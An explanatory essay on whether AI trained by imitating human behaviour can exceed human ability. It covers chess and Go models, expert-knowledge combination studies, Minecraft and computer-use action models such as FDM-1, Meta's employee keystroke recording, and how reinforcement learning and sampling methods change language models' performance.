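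A third network, with a ceiling of 1,500, failed to surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone rated 1,000 plays like someone rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player is not just a 2,000 player with random errors. Stronger players may share misunderstandings, which a vote would preserve. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the players' choices became less varied as the ceiling rose. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because such positions come mostly from openings and endings, and the variety may have fallen because better players make fewer mistakes.

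All three networks stayed within the ordinary range of human play, since Lichess starts new players at a rating of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions that a human expert could not devise.

Taking the most common action removes rare good moves along with rare mistakes. If only one player in a hundred sees a winning sacrifice, an imitator sampled at a low temperature will almost never play it.

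### Combining what different people know

A model trained on text by both lawyers and cryptographers may answer questions about both subjects, although few people could. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a large collection of invented facts that a language model could not already know. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the invented people and places. The researchers then trained a small model, GPT-2, on the paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

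Their first experiment showed a stronger form of the averaging effect. Each of 100 experts knew only 20 per cent of the facts, yet the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The correct answer did not need a majority, because it is still the most common answer if about 20 experts agree on it and the other 80 are wrong in different ways.

When experts share misconceptions, a model can surpass them in a different way, provided each expert writes mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of questions about codes, while a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On an even mixture of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If the two wrote equal amounts on each subject, a model that sampled from what it had learned would also score 60 per cent. But if each wrote 90 per cent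 of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 per cent, without any change of temperature. The earlier proof does not apply here because the two experts no longer write equally about everything.

Abreu and colleagues state the general condition for two experts, a and b. A model that samples in this way can beat both only if:

Average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

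The average is over the test questions, r is an expert's expected score on a question, and g is the share of the training text on that question which the expert wrote. The product is positive when the better expert wrote more. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Real authors don't always write mainly about what they know, and confident people write a great deal about subjects they have misunderstood.

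In a harder test, Abreu and colleagues used questions that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows which country Ana was born in and another knows that country's capital, only someone with both facts can name the capital of Ana's birthplace. They trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34 per cent of the questions that required facts from different experts, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. Training on varied rewordings of the paragraphs raised this to 37 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the country, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

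Writing down that step turns one difficult question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. This suggests that a model can often combine people's knowledge in writing before it can do so in a single step. An imitator could also produce a useful result that was new to everyone in this way. If one paper reports that a drug blocks a certain protein and another that the protein causes a disease, a model that has learned both could propose the drug as a treatment. But both findings would already be in the record. Abreu and colleagues do not claim to explain "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

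### When predicting is harder than writing

The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to doubt that training on human text limits a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting what someone will write can require more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by those primes, for example 8,633, 89, 97. The page's author chose two primes and multiplied them. A language model is given the product first, so to predict the next number reliably it must factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying.

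With primes of 300 digits, a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a log loss of about 684 on the first prime. If it could factor the product, the loss would fall to 0.69, because either prime could have been listed first. No known method can factor such a product in a practical amount of time. A model could therefore reduce its loss by developing an ability that nobody has, even though a person with a computer could easily have written the page.

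Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. An essay may have taken days to write, while the model must predict each word in one pass. People also make mistakes, and a mind that could predict exactly which ones someone will make need not be prone to them itself, just as an actress can play a fool without being one.

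The list of primes is hard to predict partly because it gives each product before the primes that were multiplied to produce it. A recording of the list's author at work might show the primes first, and a model trained on that recording would only need to multiply them. A model trained on behaviour recorded in chronological order still has to infer hidden causes, but it has less need to work backwards from results. Yudkowsky's example therefore applies more directly to text on the internet than to a recording of someone's day.

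Giving a model a hard objective also doesn't mean that training will achieve it, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will not factor large numbers. One example from the discussion of his post is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in strongly encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so a program trained on the game would almost certainly just guess, and win a third of the time.

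The researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting text is not inherently limited to human ability, but rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Human brains also predict what their senses will receive, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting all text. Physicists who found the Higgs boson, for instance, had to predict the readings of a very complicated detector. Some people also try to predict lottery numbers and, unsurprisingly, fail. Kulveit argued that both people and models have limited resources, and that what matters is how they use them.

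Kulveit applied the same reasoning to human error. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes may be to copy the process that causes them, while predicting their random slips would usually take more computation than it was worth. In that case, training would produce a model that thinks somewhat like the people it predicts. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to refute the argument that there is no reason for a model of human text to become smarter than the people who wrote it. The two agreed on that narrower point.

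Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, asked how a model's useful thinking relates to the human thinking in its data. A model could forecast a news event directly, or it could predict what a person reasoning step by step would write about the event and use that person's conclusion as its forecast. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps, whereas better results from the first would mean the model has learned its own ways to predict the event. Christiano expected a mixture, with copied steps more useful for most work until models became far more capable. Abreu and colleagues' experiment supports this expectation on a small scale, since their model did much better when it wrote out the intermediate step.

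Even if training gave a model superhuman ability, that ability might not show when the model imitates people. A chess model might calculate ten moves further than any player in its data and use this to predict which winning moves they would overlook. If it played by sampling from its predictions, it would fail to play those moves too. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly objected that describing the training task as prediction does not establish what kind of system the training produces.

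### Learning Go with and without people

The board game Go allows a direct comparison between a program trained to copy people and one trained without any human games. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network only on games between professionals. It predicted the professional's move in 55 per cent of positions, as accurately as a human player ranked 6 dan. Without looking ahead, it beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97 per cent of games.

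The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 combined a network trained to imitate human moves with reinforcement learning and a search that looked ahead during play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design that they had trained on human games.

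The network trained on human games started out stronger than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, and it remained better at predicting human moves and the winners of professional games. AlphaGo Zero still defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind (2017) explained that the program was no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

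AlphaGo Zero also discovered several of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that had been unknown. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a pattern of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in its training.

The program did not give up imitation entirely. In each position, it explored possible continuations in a search of 1,600 simulations, which produced a better set of move probabilities, π, than the network's own, p. Training then adjusted the network to reduce:

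(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The first term compares v, the network's forecast of the result, with z, the actual result. The second term is the log loss from behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrator is the search, which supplies a probability for each move. (A third, minor term keeps the network's weights small.) A better network made the search stronger, which gave the network a better demonstrator to copy. The log loss therefore didn't prevent superhuman play, but a fixed collection of human games can't improve the way the search did.

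Silver and colleagues later trained a larger version for 40 days and rated several programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the first version | Yes | 3,144 |
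| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master first learned from human games, but it surpassed human players because it went on to learn from its own games. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero, which used nearly the same algorithm without human games, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also relied on board features that people had chosen, so the human games may not account for the whole difference.

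An imitator can be far better than any person if it copies something that is. AlphaGo Zero's network is a kind of imitator, because it was trained to predict the moves its search would recommend. Without search, playing its first choice in every position, the network came within 90 Elo points of the complete AlphaGo system that had defeated the European champion in 2015.

### Whether human data sets a limit

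David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, have since extended this lesson to AI in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think it is unlikely on its own to produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They say that most of the data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used or soon will be. Existing data also lacks the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

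"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an imitator inherits its demonstrators' assumptions. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might attribute a physical event to spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Averaging many people's views would not help, because nearly everyone at the time shared the same assumptions. To escape them, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and change their minds based on the results.

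Silver and Sutton's main example of a better approach than imitation is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ahead of systems that relied more on human examples. Silver and Sutton argue that having people rate a model's answers also limits it, because it gets no credit for a strategy the rater fails to appreciate. They would rather base rewards on measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material.

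Go and formal proof suit this approach unusually well because a computer can check millions of attempts quickly and correctly, whereas a trial of a new drug may take years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from simulated games to open-ended problems in the real world, but they believe that agents which use computers and act over long periods will make this possible. In *Entry #3*, a critical reply, Sans objects that they dismiss profound difficulties and rely on speculative terms.

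The example of ancient thought is also weaker than it looks as an argument against copying people. People 5,000 years ago were wrong about nature, but their descendants corrected those errors without a more advanced species to teach them. A complete copy of those people that could act in the world should have been able to do the same. The imagined model is stuck because it has only their words and cannot test them. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore strongest against a model that learns from text and never acts. It would be much weaker against a clone that had copied how people investigate and learn, though no one has yet built one.

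Discovery also requires a way to tell a good new idea from a mistake. An imitator that samples at a high temperature will sometimes play a Go move that no professional has tried, and most such moves will be blunders. Lowering the temperature removes the blunders along with any discoveries. AlphaGo Zero could keep its new corner sequences because it played games using them and was trained on which side won.

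## Models trained on records of human action

The Go networks learned from lists of moves, which don't include what the players heard, read or did away from the board. The closest anyone has come to learning from both what a person saw and what they did is a group of models that predict a person's key presses and mouse movements from the images on their screen.

### Language games in a virtual room

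For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind recorded pairs of people in a simulated playroom full of toys and furniture. A prompt told one player what kind of request to make, such as asking the other player to lift something. The first player looked round the room and typed an instruction or question, which the second tried to carry out or answer. The researchers collected 610,608 episodes, about two years of interaction. They trained a model to predict the players' movements and words from the images on their screens and the text they had read.

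Human judges watched the model respond to recorded human instructions and decided whether it had succeeded. They judged that people in the same role succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| With extra exercises linking images to words | 37% |
| With a reward for resembling people as well | 47% |
| With practice on replayed human instructions as well | 57% |

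In the extra exercises, the network had to identify whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, and which coloured objects were in view. The simulator supplied the list of objects, so those labels did not come from the human record. The researchers also trained a second network to distinguish people's behaviour from the model's, and rewarded the model when the second network classified its behaviour as human. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward measures resemblance to people rather than success at the task.

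The models that had practised this way predicted held-out human actions less accurately than the plain clone, but did the tasks much better. Low log loss was a poor indicator of performance, as it was for the cloned driver that could see the brake light.

Each doubling of the data raised scores on a set of scripted tests by about the same amount, so large gains would require far more data. If each doubling added five percentage points, for example, a gain of 30 points would take six doublings, or 64 times as much data, which here would mean 128 years of interaction.

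The team also trained the model without the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The model could still lift an orange duck, or name its colour, almost as well as one trained on everything. In another test, a model trained on an eighth of the episodes about positioning objects, plus all the other kinds of instruction, learned more about positioning than one trained only on the full set of positioning episodes. Both tests used a version trained with the extra exercises and the reward for resembling people. The results show that the model could recombine familiar things and reuse skills, but handling an orange duck is a much smaller step than doing an unfamiliar kind of work.

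DeepMind later added a reward based on human judgement. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people watched recorded episodes and made about 5.1 million marks showing when the model moved towards or away from its goal. The researchers trained a network to predict these judgements and used its predictions as the reward. On a test of putting one object next to another, cloning had stopped improving the results, and the added training roughly doubled the success rate. In live sessions with people, the new model succeeded about 92 per cent as often as human players did. On the scripted tests, it also beat a model more than twice its size that was trained only by cloning.

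### Minecraft from online videos

The internet has far more video of people playing games than a laboratory could pay for, but the videos rarely show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) inferred the missing actions in videos of Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things. They first paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse. They then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the video before and after it. If the view swings left between two frames, the player probably moved the mouse left. This is much easier than predicting the action in advance, because it doesn't require working out what the player wants. The model identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy on new recordings.

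The team used it to label 70,000 hours of online videos and trained a second model on them by behavioural cloning. This second model could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and collect items from villages. It could also make a crafting table, which players need for most later tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Part of this gap may reflect a difference in aims more than in skill, because people who post videos play for many reasons and nobody can tell the model what to make.

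After more cloning on better-chosen recordings, which showed people building a house in ten minutes, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables as before. It also made stone tools, which take a proficient player more than two minutes and about 2,790 actions.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They rewarded the model for each item along the way. A network that started from random weights got almost nowhere. To collect one log, a player has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps, and a policy that pressed it at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A clone that had received extra training on videos of the early game did far better:

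| Item | Clone after reward training | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The percentages are shares of games. Neither method would have reached these results alone. Cloning made the model good enough to earn its first rewards, and training on those rewards then improved it well beyond the clone's performance. Baker and colleagues also had to penalise the model for departing too far from the clone's policy, because without the penalty it forgot skills it would need later while it was still practising the early ones.

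This practice took far more hours of play than the videos contained. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) puts the practice at 230,000 hours. That paper's Minecraft system uses two networks. The first, trained on 3,000 hours of recordings, produces video of a plan. The second, trained on 140 hours of practice, turns the video into key presses and mouse movements.

The Minecraft clones gained new abilities as the training data grew. Models made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of data, and made stone tools only when trained on the full 70,000 hours and then on extra recordings of house-building. But the model trained on the full collection was also about seven times the size of the others in this comparison, so the data may not account for the whole improvement. All the tests were in Minecraft, so they do not show whether the clones' learning would help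 in another game.

### One model for six hundred tasks

DeepMind built Gato to test whether cloning could put many skills into one network. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes training it on about 600 control tasks, along with text and captioned pictures. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 simulated tasks, it scored at least halfway between random play and the demonstrator's level.

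Most of the demonstrators that Gato learned to copy were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepMind generally kept only their better episodes. Gato shows how varied the behaviour of a single policy trained by imitation can be, but it is therefore weaker evidence about copying people.

DeepMind held back four tasks from Gato's training to test how it would handle new ones. Gato's context was too short for it to learn from demonstrations in its prompt, so the researchers trained it further on demonstrations of each task. Its earlier training helped on three of the four. On the fourth, an Atari boxing game, a network trained from random starting weights did better, perhaps because the game looks so different from the rest of the data.

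A test with the robot arm showed a clearer benefit. All of Gato's earlier stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, less than three hours' worth, and added some simulated ones. After training on these, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, while a clone trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Larger versions of Gato also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt. Broad cloning made a related task much quicker to learn, although the model still needed demonstrations of it.

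### FDM-1

The labelling method used for Minecraft could in principle work for almost anything people do on a screen. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, published in February 2026, describes an attempt by a small San Francisco company to apply it to computer use in general. The company built its model, FDM-1, in three stages:

1. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings for which contractors had supplied the actions.
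2. It used that model to infer the key presses and mouse movements in a collection of 11 million hours of screen video.
3. It trained FDM-1 on part of this collection to predict each action from the frames and actions before it.

Eleven million hours is about the total time 38 people spend awake in 50 years. But the collection consists of fragments of many people's activity, so it doesn't contain a continuous record of anyone's working life.

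The labelling model sometimes has to look far ahead. The key press that copies a piece of text often leaves the screen unchanged, so the model can identify it only when the text appears somewhere else. The model labels the actions it is most confident about first, then uses those labels to help with the ambiguous ones. Looking ahead cannot recover what the person heard, or what they thought about but did not act on.

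FDM-1 works at 30 frames per second and outputs individual key presses, scrolls and mouse movements. Each horizontal or vertical mouse movement is sorted into one of 49 sizes, which are closer together for small movements, where precision matters most. A video encoder compresses about an hour and 40 minutes of recording into a million tokens. OpenAI's Minecraft model could use only the previous six seconds, so FDM-1 has access to much more of the history that might explain someone's next action.

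Most developers of computer-using agents start from a language model, but Standard Intelligence did not when it built FDM-1. Because its abilities could not have come from a model already trained on text, FDM-1 is an unusually direct test of what a model can learn from recorded actions. However, its training data included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, partly to ground it in language.

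The company has shown the model making a gear in Blender, a 3D design program, and finding a bug in a mock banking app by trying unusual sequences of actions. The model also steered a real car round a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys. These demonstrations cover an impressive range for one model, but they do not show how often it succeeds. To evaluate the model, the company saves a virtual computer's state and copies it, so that the model can make thousands of attempts from the same point.

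### What the company measured

The company's own tests cover typing, memory for words and symbols, hitting targets with the mouse, operating an interface and computer-aided design. It ran each test 5,000 times at each stage of training, and used the results mainly to compare the automatically labelled videos with the contractors' recordings. Training on the videos produced better mouse control and interface use. The model learned typing and words more slowly from the videos, which the company attributes to labelling mistakes. The contractors' recordings also ran out sooner, and training then repeated them.

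Scores improved as the training runs grew, which is good evidence that inferred actions can replace most of the expensive recordings. The tests don't compare FDM-1 with a person or with other companies' agents, or measure whether it could do a morning's work in an unfamiliar program. A short target-clicking test measures whether the model can control a mouse, which an office worker needs to do, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could decide what the work requires.

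The driving test comes closest to a task outside the recorded behaviour, but FDM-1 still needed further training on just under an hour of driving. At the start of that training, it predicted correctly half of the time whether the driver pressed left, right or neither, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the driver pressed neither. The more useful comparison is with a model that had the same video encoder but no training on internet video. FDM-1 started well ahead of that model and improved faster with more data, so it had learned something from copying computer use that helped with steering.

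Standard Intelligence, which makes FDM-1, predicts in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that this line of models will surpass people on general computer tasks. It also says that transformative AI would have to generalise far beyond its training data, explore, and build skills in new environments, which it calls a substantial shift from current training. The company is researching that ability separately, so it does not present more video as a complete route to general intelligence.

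### Learning from video without labels

Induction Labs skipped the labelling stage for its model Photon-1. According to gmagazine, the company trained the model to predict a compressed description of the next frame, using 18 years of screen recordings sampled once a second. The model learned how screens change when people work, but not which key presses caused the changes. Induction Labs then taught it to act, first with fewer than 35,000 recorded examples and then through reinforcement learning on virtual computers, where a program checked whether each task was complete.

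*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorials and trained an existing model on them before the usual training on chosen examples.

| | FDM-1 | Photon-1 | VideoAgentTrek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video collected | 11 million hours | About 160,000 hours | 39,000 tutorials |
| Actions in the main training | Inferred from the video | None | Inferred from the video |
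| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No |
| Tests | The company's own | The company's own | Public benchmarks |

VideoAgentTrek's results are the easiest to compare with other work. Training on videos raised the success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a working computer, from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent. It also raised the accuracy of single steps on another test from 64.1 to 69.3 per cent. One would expect success rates to be lower than single-step accuracy when tasks take many steps, because small errors compound.

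Photon-1 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the company's computer-use test, but reinforcement learning may account for much of that result. Its results on subjects absent from the videos are more informative. After further training on 10,000 simulated billiards games, it predicted the motion of the balls with an average error of 0.47, compared with 1.15 for a language model and 1.44 for a similar network without the video training. Training on videos of people using computers had apparently taught it something about how objects move, although it needed examples of billiards to apply that knowledge.

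### Newer clones of players

NitroGen, a more recent project by Magne and colleagues, uses 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The coverage is very uneven, with over 1,000 hours for each of 15 games but more than one hour for only 846 games. First training the model to copy recorded play improved its success on unfamiliar games.

*Player-1* (2026) uses a much smaller set of 5,360 human gameplay recordings. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, writes a goal for each recording and an explanation for each turn, and the player model learns to produce this reasoning as well as the recorded action. This training only initialises the model. The explanations may differ from what the players were thinking, as with the thoughts other researchers reconstructed from legal texts.

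A study of the card game Hanabi shows how a clone can copy an action without copying the judgement behind it. Players in Hanabi can see everyone's cards except their own, and they give each other hints. People sometimes play a card that nobody has hinted at, because they infer from the state of the game that it is safe. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that a clone trained on 1,700 human games also played such cards, but not in the situations where people did. The clone copied people well in situations where it had many examples. Clones trained on more games preserved more of the structure of play of the players they copied, so a larger set of human games might fix this.

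### Meta's recordings of its employees

Online videos lack recorded key presses and contractors are expensive, but Meta had another source of data in its own staff. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the company began installing software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in chosen apps and websites. A spokesperson said that models meant to help with everyday computer tasks needed real examples of how people do them. An internal memo mentioned dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

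Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a broader, longer-term aim of having agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

This record was better than those behind FDM-1 in that it contained the actual key presses. If Meta had kept each person's data in order for long enough, the record might also have shown employees learning new tools over months. But the screenshots were only occasional, so they missed most of what employees saw between actions, and recording only a list of work apps left out most of the rest of their day.

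According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta at first gave employees no way to opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. They feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that the resulting models would replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It halted the programme later that month, after an engineer found that the data, including private conversations, were accessible across the company.

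In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any models on them, so the episode provides no evidence about how well such cloning works. It does show a practical obstacle to the original proposal, because a record complete enough to explain what someone does at work will also contain things they and their colleagues need to keep private, although the volunteers in Cohen's imagined household would have agreed to this.

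### Robots

A computer agent can directly use a person's recorded keystrokes, but a robot can't use a person's muscle movements in the same way because its body is different. 1X, which makes a humanoid robot called NEO, uses two models to address this. The first is a video model trained on internet footage, then on first-person video of people, and finally on NEO's own recordings. Given a written instruction, it generates a video of what should happen. The second, an inverse dynamics model, uses what it has learned from the robot's recordings to work out which movements would take NEO from each frame to the next.

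*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but argues that video generators designed to make digital content are unsuited to physical work. It presents LingBot-VA 2.0, a model built for robots from the start.

Recordings of computer use may also help robots. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues trained models on desktop activity, mainly games, before adapting them to physical tasks, because robot data is so expensive to collect. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) reports that they used 259 hours of human demonstrations and about 1,000 hours of automatically labelled play. This is far less than FDM-1's collection, but Choi and colleagues found that it prepared models effectively for robot tasks. FDM-1's driving test also suggests that training on computer use can help with physical tasks.

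Some developers of robot policies then add learning from experience, as Guo and colleagues did with an operator's corrections. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that builds on Gato's approach and can handle objects, navigate, play games and operate software. Supervised training produced a capable agent that "rarely exhibits robustness to mistakes", because the demonstrations were not varied enough. The developers finished its training with reinforcement learning so that it could practise in situations its own actions had created.

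## What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Like those robot agents, language models learn first by imitation and then from rewards, but on a far larger scale. If text counts as behaviour, a base model has copied more human behaviour than any other system trained by imitation. Researchers can best separate the effects of copying and reward in small open models, whose weights are public from both before and after the reward training. Outsiders cannot examine the systems with the most impressive results in this way.

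### From prediction to reward

The first two stages of training, text prediction and supervised fine-tuning, are forms of behavioural cloning. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers and is trained according to their scores. The score may reflect human preferences, but for mathematics and programming a simple program can assign it by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code on a set of tests. The program awards 1 for success and 0 for failure.

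A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less so. This is close to cloning, except that the model produces the demonstrations itself and the checking program's scores determine which ones it copies.

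The method can only strengthen answers that the model already gives occasionally. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 34 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of eight. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.08 per cent. As in Minecraft, imitation supplies the early successes that reinforcement learning needs.

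### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is:

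1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem 30 per cent of the time and the hard one 2 per cent. After reward training, it solves the easy problem 90 per cent of the time but never solves the hard one. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average score from 16 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the base model is almost certain to solve the easy problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the hard one, so it averages 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

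Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared several Qwen2.5 base models and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained by reward on mathematics problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On one test, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

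With so many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which is what we would expect if training had mostly made existing solutions more common. That check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. But on a hard competition exam, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

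### Better answers from an unchanged model

If reward training mainly makes good answers more common, a different way of sampling might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sharpening the probabilities of whole answers, raising each probability to a power α, which they set to 4. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time.

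Sampling at a low temperature and sharpening whole answers can favour different first steps. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A 40 per cent of the time, and A always leads to the same ending. It begins with step B 60 per cent of the time, and B leads to three different endings, each with an overall probability of 20 per cent. A temperature of 0.25 weights each first step by the fourth power of its probability, so the model chooses B about 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening applies the same power to whole answers. The single answer that starts with A has weight 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, while the three that start with B have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0048. The model now chooses A about 84 per cent of the time, because each answer that starts with B is only half as probable as the one that starts with A.

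No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The method then keeps one of the two versions, using a rule based on how probable each is under the model. After ten rewrites the model moves on to the next block. On the mathematics test this took nearly nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

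They compared the method with GRPO training on mathematics problems. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question, were:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, whole answers sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

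Sampling at low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of reward training's improvement in mathematics, and sharpening the distribution over whole answers achieved 87 per cent. The sampler worked without a program to check its answers, so the base model must already have given correct solutions relatively high probability. Over many attempts, the sampler also kept the variety that reward training had lost.

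The comparison covers small models and a modest amount of reward training on one subject, far less than the leading companies do. One of the three models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its programming score fell from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent after the reward training, so the sampler's lead on the same test, where it scored 73.2 per cent, is partly due to how badly that training went. Two follow-ups focus on where in an answer to start rewriting. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty as a guide, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, cuts answers at decision points.

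### When a likelier answer amounts to a new ability

Making existing steps more reliable can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half of the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If reward training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the proof 36 per cent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the proof in 1,000 attempts, so the trained model would have a new ability by the pass@k measure.

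This is one reason to expect different results from longer training. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reported a run of more than 2,000 training steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed however many attempts the researchers gave it, while on others they found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. But the starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reward, so it had not learned only by copying people.

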